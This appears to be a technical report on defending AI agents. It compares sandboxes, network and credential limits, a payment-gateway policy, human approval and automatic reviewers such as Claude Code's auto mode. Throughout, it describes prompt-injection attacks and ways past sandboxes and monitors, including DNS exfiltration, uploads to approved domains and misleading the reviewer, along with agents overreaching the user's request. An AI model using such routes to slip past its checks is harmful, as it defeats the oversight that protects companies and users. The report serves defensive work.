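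Once the code was running in the healthcare deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%, but these delays were small compared with the model's response time. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a comparison on ARM processors, Kata had the lowest web-server throughput at almost every file size. Firecracker's own memory overhead was about 3 MB per virtual machine in 2020, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, which simulates a fuller range of hardware. In a memory test in *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), containers and gVisor slowed down as other workloads competed for the host's kernel, while Firecracker's performance stayed steady after startup.

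The choice may depend on compatibility. Programs cannot use Linux features that gVisor has not reimplemented, which can break build tools that rely on exact system call behaviour. But gVisor's default mode needs no virtualisation support, so it suits companies whose servers are rented VMs. Graphics processors are awkward to use with VMs. The design in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a VM unless the agent and the user both need the graphics processor, in which case it uses a container. It treats the container as the weaker boundary.

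| Option | Kernel that handles the code's calls | What a flaw in that kernel means | Median time to first reply (Segarra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host's | The attacker may control the host | 3 ms for a plain process, before any sandbox setup |
| Container | Host's | The attacker may control the host and every container on it | Not tested |
| gVisor | gVisor's Sentry | The attacker still needs a flaw in the host's kernel | 161 ms |
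| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Guest's | The attacker still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or its devices | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot |
| Full VM | Guest's | As for a microVM, with more devices to attack | Not tested |
| Separate machine | That machine's own | The attacker controls that machine | Not tested |

### One command in Claude Code

On employees' laptops, the more common problem may be having no sandbox at all. Prasakis asked 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. He recruited them through his own network and online groups, and warns against generalising from the result. It is still a reason to favour sandboxes that come with the agent and need little setup, as Claude Code's does.

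Suppose a developer at the invented company uses Claude Code on a Mac to maintain the program that reads invoices. The agent runs the project's tests, which use a package that an attacker has tampered with. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, describes what would happen if the developer had turned the sandbox on.

Claude Code starts the command under a Seatbelt policy (on Linux it would use bubblewrap), and every program the command launches inherits the same restrictions. The tampered package writes a file in the project folder, which the policy allows. It then tries to change a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That file is outside the project folder, so the kernel blocks the change whether or not anything has recognised it as hostile.

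The kernel restricts reading much less. By default, a command can read the whole computer except certain denied directories, so the package may be able to open the developer's private documents. The company can prevent this by denying access to the home directory and allowing only the project folder within it.

Now the package tries to send a document to an outside server. The sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside it. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of approved domains. If the hostname isn't covered, the proxy prompts the developer for approval, or blocks the request automatically if the company permits only centrally approved domains. However, the proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub can let data leak out.

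A sandbox needs both file and network restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network restrictions, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files, and without file restrictions, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Under the default settings, a hijacked command could still read most of the disk and send what it found to any approved domain that accepts uploads, so the post's claim that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" is too strong for those settings.

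The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and its connectors to other services rely on its permission system instead. When the agent operates applications on screen, it uses the developer's real desktop. Docker does not work inside the sandbox, so a user may add it to a list of commands that run outside. If a restriction causes another command to fail, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's permission, unless the company has disabled this option.

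If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company that relies on the sandbox should change this default so that commands fail instead. On Linux, the sandbox depends on a tool called bubblewrap, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a feature that bubblewrap needs unless an administrator adds an exception. A company could therefore switch on sandboxing across its Linux laptops and still have agents running unconfined. An inventory that recorded only whether sandboxing was switched on would miss this. It might also miss folders that employees have allowed the agent to write to, because Claude Code merges their personal lists of writable folders with the company's list.

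Anthropic's hosted version, Claude Code on the web, runs each session in a cloud sandbox and keeps the user's GitHub token outside it. Code in the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, including whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch, before it attaches the GitHub token.

### Files that the agent should not write

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by the company's AI Red Team in January 2026, is stricter than Claude Code's defaults. It argues that the operating system should enforce restrictions, because a coding application can check a command before it runs but cannot monitor what the programs started by that command do. One of its three mandatory controls limits network connections, and the other two concern files.

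The agent must not write outside its workspace, the folder for the current project, without the user's approval. Some files elsewhere run automatically, and others determine where programs send data. An agent that changes one of them can cause harm later, from outside the sandbox and with the user's full access. NVIDIA wants company-wide rules to protect the most sensitive locations even if the user approves a change.

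The agent must not change its own configuration either, even inside the workspace. Coding tools often let a project define the commands that start connectors, as well as hooks, which are commands that run on certain events. Both frequently run outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it. Instruction files can also shape the agent's behaviour in every later session. NVIDIA therefore does not allow the agent to make these changes even with approval, so the user has to make them by hand.

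Several further controls are recommended rather than mandatory:

- Blocking reads outside the workspace makes it harder for an attacker to explore the machine and find secrets.
- Sandboxing the whole coding application, with its hooks and connectors, removes the gap that arises when only shell commands are inside.
- A VM or Kata container keeps a kernel flaw from exposing the host.
- Asking again each time an action would break the isolation rules prevents one approval from becoming a permanent exception.
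- Clearing out or replacing the sandbox stops code and secrets from building up in it.

NVIDIA's ranking of the first item is debatable. On a laptop with confidential files, limiting what the agent can read seems as important as limiting what it can write, especially if its approved domains include a site that accepts uploads. Claude Code's defaults don't follow NVIDIA's advice on reads. They also depart from its advice on approvals, because a developer can approve a domain permanently.

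The remaining permissions fall into tiers. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may perform specific operations elsewhere that its work requires. Everything else needs case-by-case approval. This keeps approval requests rare enough for the user to read them, if the company has chosen the workspace sensibly. If a developer opens their whole home directory as a project, the agent can read and change nearly everything in it without approval.

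### Software that acts on what the agent leaves behind

NVIDIA's rule about configuration files addresses one case of a wider problem. A sandbox restricts code while it runs, but doesn't control what other programs later do with the files that code produced. Suppose the agent writes a build script inside its workspace, as it should, and the company's build server then runs the script with access to production systems. The agent's code has now run outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox worked as designed.

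By Anderson's reasoning, an editor, a version-control program or a build server is part of the boundary if it acts on the agent's output with more authority than the agent has. The company needs to list these programs, keep them patched and limit what they do automatically with files from the agent.

People can also carry output across the sandbox boundary. The accounts-payable agent's shell might return a workbook, which a clerk opens on a computer with access to the payroll. The clerk's spreadsheet program then has to safely handle a file that a supplier may have influenced. It would be safer for the harness to accept only a number, the invoice total, because a program can check a number completely, which is rarely possible with a workbook.

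Coding agents need to return files, so their output cannot be very narrow. In *Steerability via constraints*, the agent copies a read-only version of the project into its sandbox and cannot write to the original. *Tracekit Box* decides on each file separately before it accepts the agent's changes, and *Sandlock* lets the user preview the changes and then keep or discard them all. KVM-Agent quarantines files that the user retrieves from the VM, though Nagashima warns that exported code still needs scrutiny. A reviewer can miss a malicious line in a long change, so the build server's access should also be limited.

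### Matching the isolation to the work

A microVM for each invoice, with no network connection and no credentials, suits the accounts-payable agent well because strangers' attachments can influence the code it runs. The added delay is small, and the shell only has to return a total. If the company's servers cannot run microVMs, gVisor would be a sensible replacement. An ordinary container would be cheaper to set up, but given the results for Mythos Preview, the saving would be justified only with very prompt patching and careful configuration.

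If a workload fits several rows of the table below, the company should apply the precautions from all of them. For example, a coding agent might need a graphics processor and also handle code from strangers.

| Workload | Where to run the code | Why | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls fixed tools and runs no code | No separate code sandbox | The tools' own permissions set the limits | Credentials, and checks inside each tool |
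| A developer's agent works on a familiar project and needs few new packages | Operating-system sandbox that must start before any command runs | It starts quickly and works with existing tools | Readable files, tools outside the sandbox, kernel updates |
| A coding agent installs software or opens unfamiliar projects | MicroVM, or a full VM if it needs a desktop | It can have administrator rights without controlling the host | Shared folders, clipboard, tokens inside the VM |
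| A server agent writes code after reading strangers' text | New microVM or Kata container for each task | A flaw in the guest kernel does not expose the host | Network access and the format of the results |
| The same work on servers without virtualisation support | gVisor, with a new sandbox for each task | It separates the code from the host's kernel without special hardware | Missing Linux features, slower file access |
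| One task runs hundreds of very short commands | One microVM for the task, with lighter sandboxes inside if commands need different access | The task pays the start-up cost only once | Leftover data, if the company reuses the VM |
| The code needs a graphics processor | Container on a machine with no other sensitive work | Sharing the processor with a VM may be impractical | The shared kernel, device access, patching |
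| Different customers' code runs on the same service | Separate VM for each customer | One customer's code cannot use a shared kernel to reach another's data | Side channels between VMs, shared storage |
| A compromise of any shared host would be unacceptable | Separate physical machine | No trusted work runs on the agent's machine | Credentials, network access, recovery from outside |

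## Limiting network access, credentials and tools

Even perfect isolation leaves an agent with all the access the company gave it. A microVM with no network connection would keep a hostile attachment away from the invented company's server, but the accounts-payable agent could still pay the wrong supplier. This wouldn't require a flaw in the microVM, because the harness sends payments through the payment interface with a credential that the company supplied for that purpose.

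*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction that tries to charge $500. The charge goes through because the sandbox permits connections to the payment service. A sandbox has rules about files, processes and network connections, but not about the size of a charge. Besides sandboxing the agent, the company has to limit which destinations it can contact, which credentials it can use and which calls its tools will accept.

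### Network destinations

The safest policy blocks every connection by default and allows only those the work requires. The Python shell needs no connections, while the harness needs to reach the model's provider, the mail server, the ledger and the payment interface. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which reports on six months of attacks by the company's testers, shows that such limits help even when an agent is easy to manipulate. Where the network rules were narrow and enforced, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

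Enforcing the company's list usually takes a firewall and a proxy. The firewall, outside the sandbox, blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Without it, a program could ignore the proxy and connect directly. The proxy checks hostnames against the list, as Claude Code's does. Hostnames work better than numerical addresses because large services often change their addresses or share them with other services.

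The company also has to control how programs look up hostnames. To find the numerical address for a hostname, a program sends the name to a resolver, which may forward it to a server run by the domain's owner. Code that can look up any hostname could therefore leak small amounts of data to an outsider by putting them in the name, even if the firewall blocked every later connection. The company can close this channel by giving the sandbox no resolver and having the proxy look up only the names on its list. The proxy should also check the address it receives, because the owner of an approved domain could point that domain at a machine inside the company's network.

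As in Claude Code's sandbox, data can still leave through an approved site that accepts uploads. If the company approves a file-sharing site because some suppliers put large invoices there, an attacker can open an account on the same site, and an upload to that account would pass the hostname check. Blocking uploads would only partly solve the problem, because a request to read a page can also carry data in the page's address.

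The proxy could decrypt the traffic and check the account and operation as well as the hostname, but it would then have access to everything the agent sends. ceLLMate, a research system for agents that use a web browser, makes a similar check inside the browser. According to Uchibeke, it translates each web request into the action it performs and refuses any action that its policy does not allow. In a small test, it blocked all 12 simulated injection attacks and added 7–15% to response times. Someone has to describe each site's actions before ceLLMate can check them.

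Taking the site off the list is often simpler. A separate program can download the invoice and give the agent only the file. For coding agents, a company-run store of approved packages can replace the public package sites. The mail server will forward an email to anyone, so the mailbox tool itself has to check the recipient.

### Credentials

When network rules blocked the direct routes out, NVIDIA's testers still stole credentials by getting agents to reveal them in chat replies. A company can't close that channel because users need the agent's replies, so it has to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them.

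Conventional software often receives passwords through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can execute commands can read the variables too. A separate service can instead hold the credential and attach it to requests after they leave the agent's environment, as Claude Code on the web does with GitHub tokens. The agent then cannot reveal the credential, but it can still misuse it by sending requests through the service.

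An agent needs its own identity in access rules and bank records, as well as in the company's registry, so that it isn't mistaken for a clerk. In a post of 27 August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, called for agents to have unique identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them.

NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual employees' credentials and were open to any authorised user of the internal network. An employee without access to a system might be able to reach it by asking one of these agents. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can use each agent and matching its permissions to those of the person making the request.

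OpenAI recommends tying an agent's access to a single task. Suppose an invoice arrives from a supplier called Brandt Pumps. The company's mail software matches the sender to a supplier record, and an identity service issues a task token that names the agent, the run and the supplier. The harness exchanges this token for narrower ones. One might allow the agent to read Brandt's ledger records for ten minutes, and another to request a payment on one of Brandt's orders. Someone who stole the ledger token could not request a payment with it, or use it at all after ten minutes.

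The identity service can also use a standard called DPoP to bind a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, an article in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, lists DPoP among the existing standards that NIST's August post suggests for agents. But neither the key nor a short token lifetime helps if an injected instruction takes over the agent during the run, because the agent then has both the key and a token that is still valid.

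OpenAI distinguishes between holding a credential and having the authority to act. A credential identifies the calling agent to the payment interface, but it doesn't show that anyone asked for the payment. In OpenAI's subscription scenario, the agent could pay the vendor but had no authority to renew the contract.

Authority becomes harder to follow when one agent delegates work to another. Tallam points out that existing policy engines usually consider only the most recent caller, and proposes keeping the whole chain. If C₁ is the set of actions open to the person who started the work, and C₂ to Cₙ are the sets open to each agent in turn, the last agent's authority is

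C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ,

excluding any permission that has expired. Suppose the head of accounts payable can read the ledger, pay suppliers and change their records. The accounts-payable agent can read and pay, and it asks a helper agent that can read the ledger and change records. The only action they all share is reading the ledger. The helper may change records when the purchasing department asks, but not when the accounts-payable agent does. This prevents an agent from gaining extra authority by asking another agent for help, although the accounts-payable agent can still misuse the authority it already has.

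### One payment through a gateway

The invented company can check each payment in a gateway, a service through which every payment request must pass. Only the gateway holds the bank credential. A policy for the company's dollar account, using the limits from the earlier calculation, might look like this:

```
When an agent requests a payment:

    # Identity
    refuse if the token is invalid or expired
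    refuse if token.agent is not "accounts-payable"

    # Task and arguments, checked against records the agent cannot edit
    order = the purchase order named in the request
    refuse if there is no such order
    refuse if order.supplier is not token.supplier
    refuse if the currency is not US dollars
    refuse if amount <= 0 or amount > 5,000
    hold for a person if the bank account is not the supplier's approved one

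    # Running totals, checked and updated in one indivisible step
    refuse if amount > order.unpaid_balance
    refuse if the account has made 40 payments in the last hour
    refuse if amount + the last 24 hours' payments > 100,000
    subtract amount from order.unpaid_balance
    add the payment to the hourly and 24-hour totals

    send the payment with the gateway's own bank credential

If any check cannot run: refuse
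```

The agent requests $4,200 for Brandt's order, which has an unpaid balance of $4,200. The gateway finds that the token is valid and covers this supplier. It looks up the order and the approved bank account in its own records, because an injected instruction could have supplied false values in the request. The amount is within every limit, so the gateway updates the totals and sends the payment. Other requests have different results:

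| Request during the Brandt run | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same $4,200 payment a second time | Refused | The order has no unpaid balance |
| $4,200 to a new account named in the email | Held | The account is not the approved one |
| $4,200 on another supplier's order | Refused | The task covers only Brandt |
| $300 to renew a software subscription | Refused | There is no purchase order |
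| $4,200 for pumps that never arrived | Paid | The policy doesn't check delivery |

The gateway has to check and update the totals in one step because the company may process several invoices at once. Suppose the account has paid out $95,800 in the last 24 hours and two runs each request $4,200. Either payment would fit on its own, bringing the total to exactly $100,000. If the gateway checked both requests before recording either, it would approve both and the total would reach $104,200.

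Checking the order's balance also reduces how much the company could lose to dishonest suppliers already on the list. The payment limits alone would let the agent send existing suppliers up to $100,000 in any 24 hours by paying invoices twice or inflating the amounts. With the balance check, a supplier can receive no more than the unpaid balance of the company's orders from it. The check only works if the agent cannot create or edit orders and no other program can send payments without going through the gateway.

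### Evidence from tests of authorisation

Uchibeke built the Open Agent Passport, a general version of such a check. Each agent has a signed passport that lists its capabilities and limits. Before the agent framework runs a tool, it sends the request to a policy engine, which checks that the passport is active and includes the required capability. The engine then applies the rules for that kind of action and signs a record of its decision. If it finds no matching policy, it refuses the request. The rules can only compare values and check whether items appear on a list, so the engine needs no model and always makes the same decision for the same inputs.

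Over 1,000 requests, the online service took a median of 53 milliseconds to return a decision, excluding network latency. A local version took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it started a new Python process each time. Eight online checks would add less than half a second to an invoice run.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy engine blocked only five requests. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

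The second result is less impressive than it sounds. The paper describes the strictest policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so the agent could not make any transfers. Elsewhere it describes the policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits. That would make a more useful test, but the paper does not report how many legitimate transfers went through. The participants also chose which level to attempt. The contest shows that persuading a model does not change a rule enforced outside it, but not that a company can write a policy that stops bad payments while letting good ones through. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

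Uchibeke reports that another system, PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs where it enforced the policies. PCAS uses a more expressive policy language, so its rules can build on one another.

The position of the check matters as much as its accuracy. The Open Agent Passport relies on the agent framework to call the policy engine before each tool runs. Commands from a shell that can reach the bank directly would bypass the check, as would an attacker who controlled the framework. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The invented company follows this advice with its gateway, which holds the only credential the bank accepts for payments.

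### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A gateway can approve every call in a harmful sequence. Suppose the company owes a supplier $12,000 on one order. The agent makes three payments of $4,000, each below the $5,000 limit and within the order's balance. If the company set the limit so that a person would see large purchases, the agent has bypassed that check. The company could fix this by also limiting the total paid on each order without approval.

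Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport has this weakness because it judges each call independently. Its sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, which version 1.0 cannot enforce unless something else supplies the running total. Uchibeke's draft of version 1.1 adds totals over a period. These would catch split payments but not the agent that reads one supplier's prices in the ledger and emails them to another, because those calls have no amount to add up.

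Stopping the email requires a record of where the data came from. A simple rule of the kind Tallam proposes would block external messages once the agent has read confidential records. At the invented company, the agent reads the ledger for every invoice, so the rule would prevent it from ever emailing a supplier to ask about a missing order number.

Data-flow tracking is more precise. The system labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and anything derived from that data inherits the labels. The label on Brandt's prices would allow the agent to send them to Brandt but not to a competitor. A bank account number copied from an email would be labeled "untrusted", and the payment tool would reject it even if the agent had first saved it in the ledger. For this to work across the company's 2,000 separate runs a day, the ledger has to store the labels with the data.

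Labels become less precise when the labelled data passes through a language model. If the model reads two suppliers' prices and writes one message, the system usually cannot determine which words depend on which price. It has to label the whole message with both sources and block it from going to either supplier. The company can reduce this problem by giving each run only the records it needs.

CaMeL, a design that Tallam cites, derives the steps of a task and the flow of data between them from the user's trusted request. At the invented company, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the order, compare the amounts and request payment. The invoice could supply an amount, but a sentence hidden in it could not add a step. That sentence might still cause the model to misread the amount, so the gateway's checks are still needed.

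The drawback is that the agent can no longer adapt to what it reads. A supplier might reasonably ask the company to divide an invoice between two orders. If the plan doesn't allow for this, a person has to do it. If 5% of the company's invoices contained an unexpected but legitimate request, clerks would have to handle 100 invoices a day, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. The computing time is trivial by comparison, as Tallam's engine makes each decision in less than ten microseconds.

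A company comparing such designs should therefore run the same tasks with and without the controls, and count both the attacks that succeed and the legitimate tasks the agent completes. Tallam proposes evaluating safety and usefulness together in this way. If the company counted only successful attacks, a policy that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Connectors that change after approval

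A connector lets an agent use tools that belong to another service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to agents. The connector sends the harness a definition of each tool, including its name, description and accepted arguments, and the harness adds this text to the model's context. Whoever operates the connector can change these definitions later. A new definition might add an action the company never approved or contain an injected instruction in its description.

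The gateway can keep a cryptographic hash of each tool definition a reviewer approved and refuse calls to a tool whose definition no longer matches. The harness should make the same check before showing the definition to the model, because a malicious description could influence calls to other tools.

A fingerprint of a tool's definition does not detect changes to the code behind it. If the connector runs on the company's own servers, the company can pin the software version and review each update. If it runs on someone else's servers, the operator can change how a tool behaves without changing its definition. The company then has to limit the possible damage by giving the connector a token with narrow permissions, sending it only the data the task needs, and treating its replies as untrusted.

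Some add-ons are malicious from the beginning, including some skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Uchibeke cites Cisco research that found more than 820 malicious skills, about a fifth of the registry for the agent framework OpenClaw. They contained prompt injections, hidden remote access and code for stealing tokens. OpenAI prefers skills that the organisation owns, with known reviewers and dependencies, and warns that scanning a skill does not replace knowing where it came from. The organisation should also be able to switch off a single connector without stopping every agent.

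### NIST's tenets and NVIDIA's platform

NIST is still working on agent identity. In February 2026, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how companies might identify agents and how existing standards would need to change. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

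Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's ten tenets, which call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the organisation can revoke. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it has not yet published its practical guide. A company can use the tenets to plan its controls, but they are not yet a finished standard it can claim to meet.

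NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, and the platform is partly available. OpenShell, its open-source software, runs each agent in a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* explains that a supervisor paired with each sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy. OpenShell also includes a router that helps keep credentials away from the agent, according to Open Source For You. Its "gateway" component manages policies, authentication and sandboxes, unlike the payment gateway described above.

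The platform's other main part, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor and can quarantine an agent that exceeds its limits. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as part of a reference design that requires NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processor. In one NVIDIA system, this processor sits between the agent and its model, so Sentry can monitor the agent even if an attacker controls the software around it.

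An NVIDIA executive told reporters that the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if AI developers had been using it in their evaluations. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports this claim but doesn't report any test of it. For the accounts-payable agent, OpenShell could enforce the destination list and protect credentials, but the company would still have to supply the rules about orders, suppliers and amounts.

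## Approving actions, by people and by automatic reviewers

The invented company's payment gateway holds a request if the bank account is not the supplier's approved one. The gateway can't check whether the supplier has changed banks, so someone has to decide whether to approve it. A clerk can phone the supplier on a number the company had before the request.

Approval by a person takes time, so a company should save it for serious actions that a rule can't settle. OpenAI puts changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions in this group. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process in which rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

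*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

### What the approver needs to see

A useful approval prompt would show the clerk that the agent is trying to pay Brandt Pumps $4,200 for a named order, that the money would go to an account first mentioned in today's email, and that the company may not get it back. "Allow the payment tool to run?" omits all of this information. OpenAI recommends showing the effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than only the name of a familiar service. The gateway should take these details from the payment request and its own records, not from the agent's description.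 If the amount or account changes after the clerk approves, the gateway should require a new approval.

Most approval prompts in commercial coding agents show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent run every action without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that did not explain the effect. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

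Sometimes even an exact description of the next action is not enough for an approver to judge it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the report.

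The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones. Each screen received 120 decisions of each kind:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
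| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests were harmful, whereas reviewers at work rarely see a harmful request, so they may pay less attention.

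### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%.

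A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline suggests fatigue, but the low starting rate suggests that many testers were not reading or understanding the prompts from the start. Testers also had less to lose in the test environment than on their own projects.

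Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that lets the agent run almost anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

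Asking users to approve larger decisions may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Asking users to write rules in advance looks less promising. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written policies with human approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, the written policies blocked the least overreach, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

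### What the 84% figure counts

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because commands can run within its limits without approval. In an October 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal usage. The post does not say how many people or sessions this covered or how Anthropic made the comparison. A company with different projects and sandbox settings could see a very different reduction.

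The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Suppose 2 of the 100 original prompts concerned harmful actions. The number of prompts could fall by 84% whether the sandbox blocks both actions or allows both without a prompt because they are uploads to an approved website. To find out whether people review the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, a company could plant dangerous requests before and after turning on the sandbox.

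### How automatic reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send approval requests to another model instead of a person. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended that default to every plan. A company that has not set a permission mode may therefore be using an automatic reviewer. Administrators can set the mode centrally or turn auto mode off.

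In auto mode, Claude Code allows file reads and most edits inside the project folder without review. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, which checks them against rules about, for example, destroying data or weakening security. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the particular action. An instruction to "clean up old branches", for example, does not clearly authorise deleting branches that colleagues share.

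Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' results. This keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier and malicious text in a web page from reaching it directly. But the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

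The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex relies on its sandbox first and reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent that receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing context. This added context helps it interpret a request but exposes it to any malicious text in the tool results. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer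 into approving commands.

Neither product reviews everything the agent does. In an illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

### Misses and false alarms

An automatic reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one. The developers have published rates for both errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was ambiguous.

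| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode on ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 actions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode on real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode on the commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 commands | Missed 11% |
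| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 253 actions, harmful and harmless | Missed 81.0% of harmful actions |
| Auto-review on synthetic actions beyond the user's request | Not published | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections | Not published | Missed 0.7% |

A reviewer with a 17% miss rate lets through 17 of every 100 harmful actions that an agent attempts, compared with about six at 5.7% and 81 at 81%. How often harm occurs also depends on how often the agent attempts harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer with the 17% miss rate will let through one harmful action about every 59,000 actions.

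The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

That weakness helps explain the much worse result on ambiguous tasks. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allowed without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of harmless ones. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

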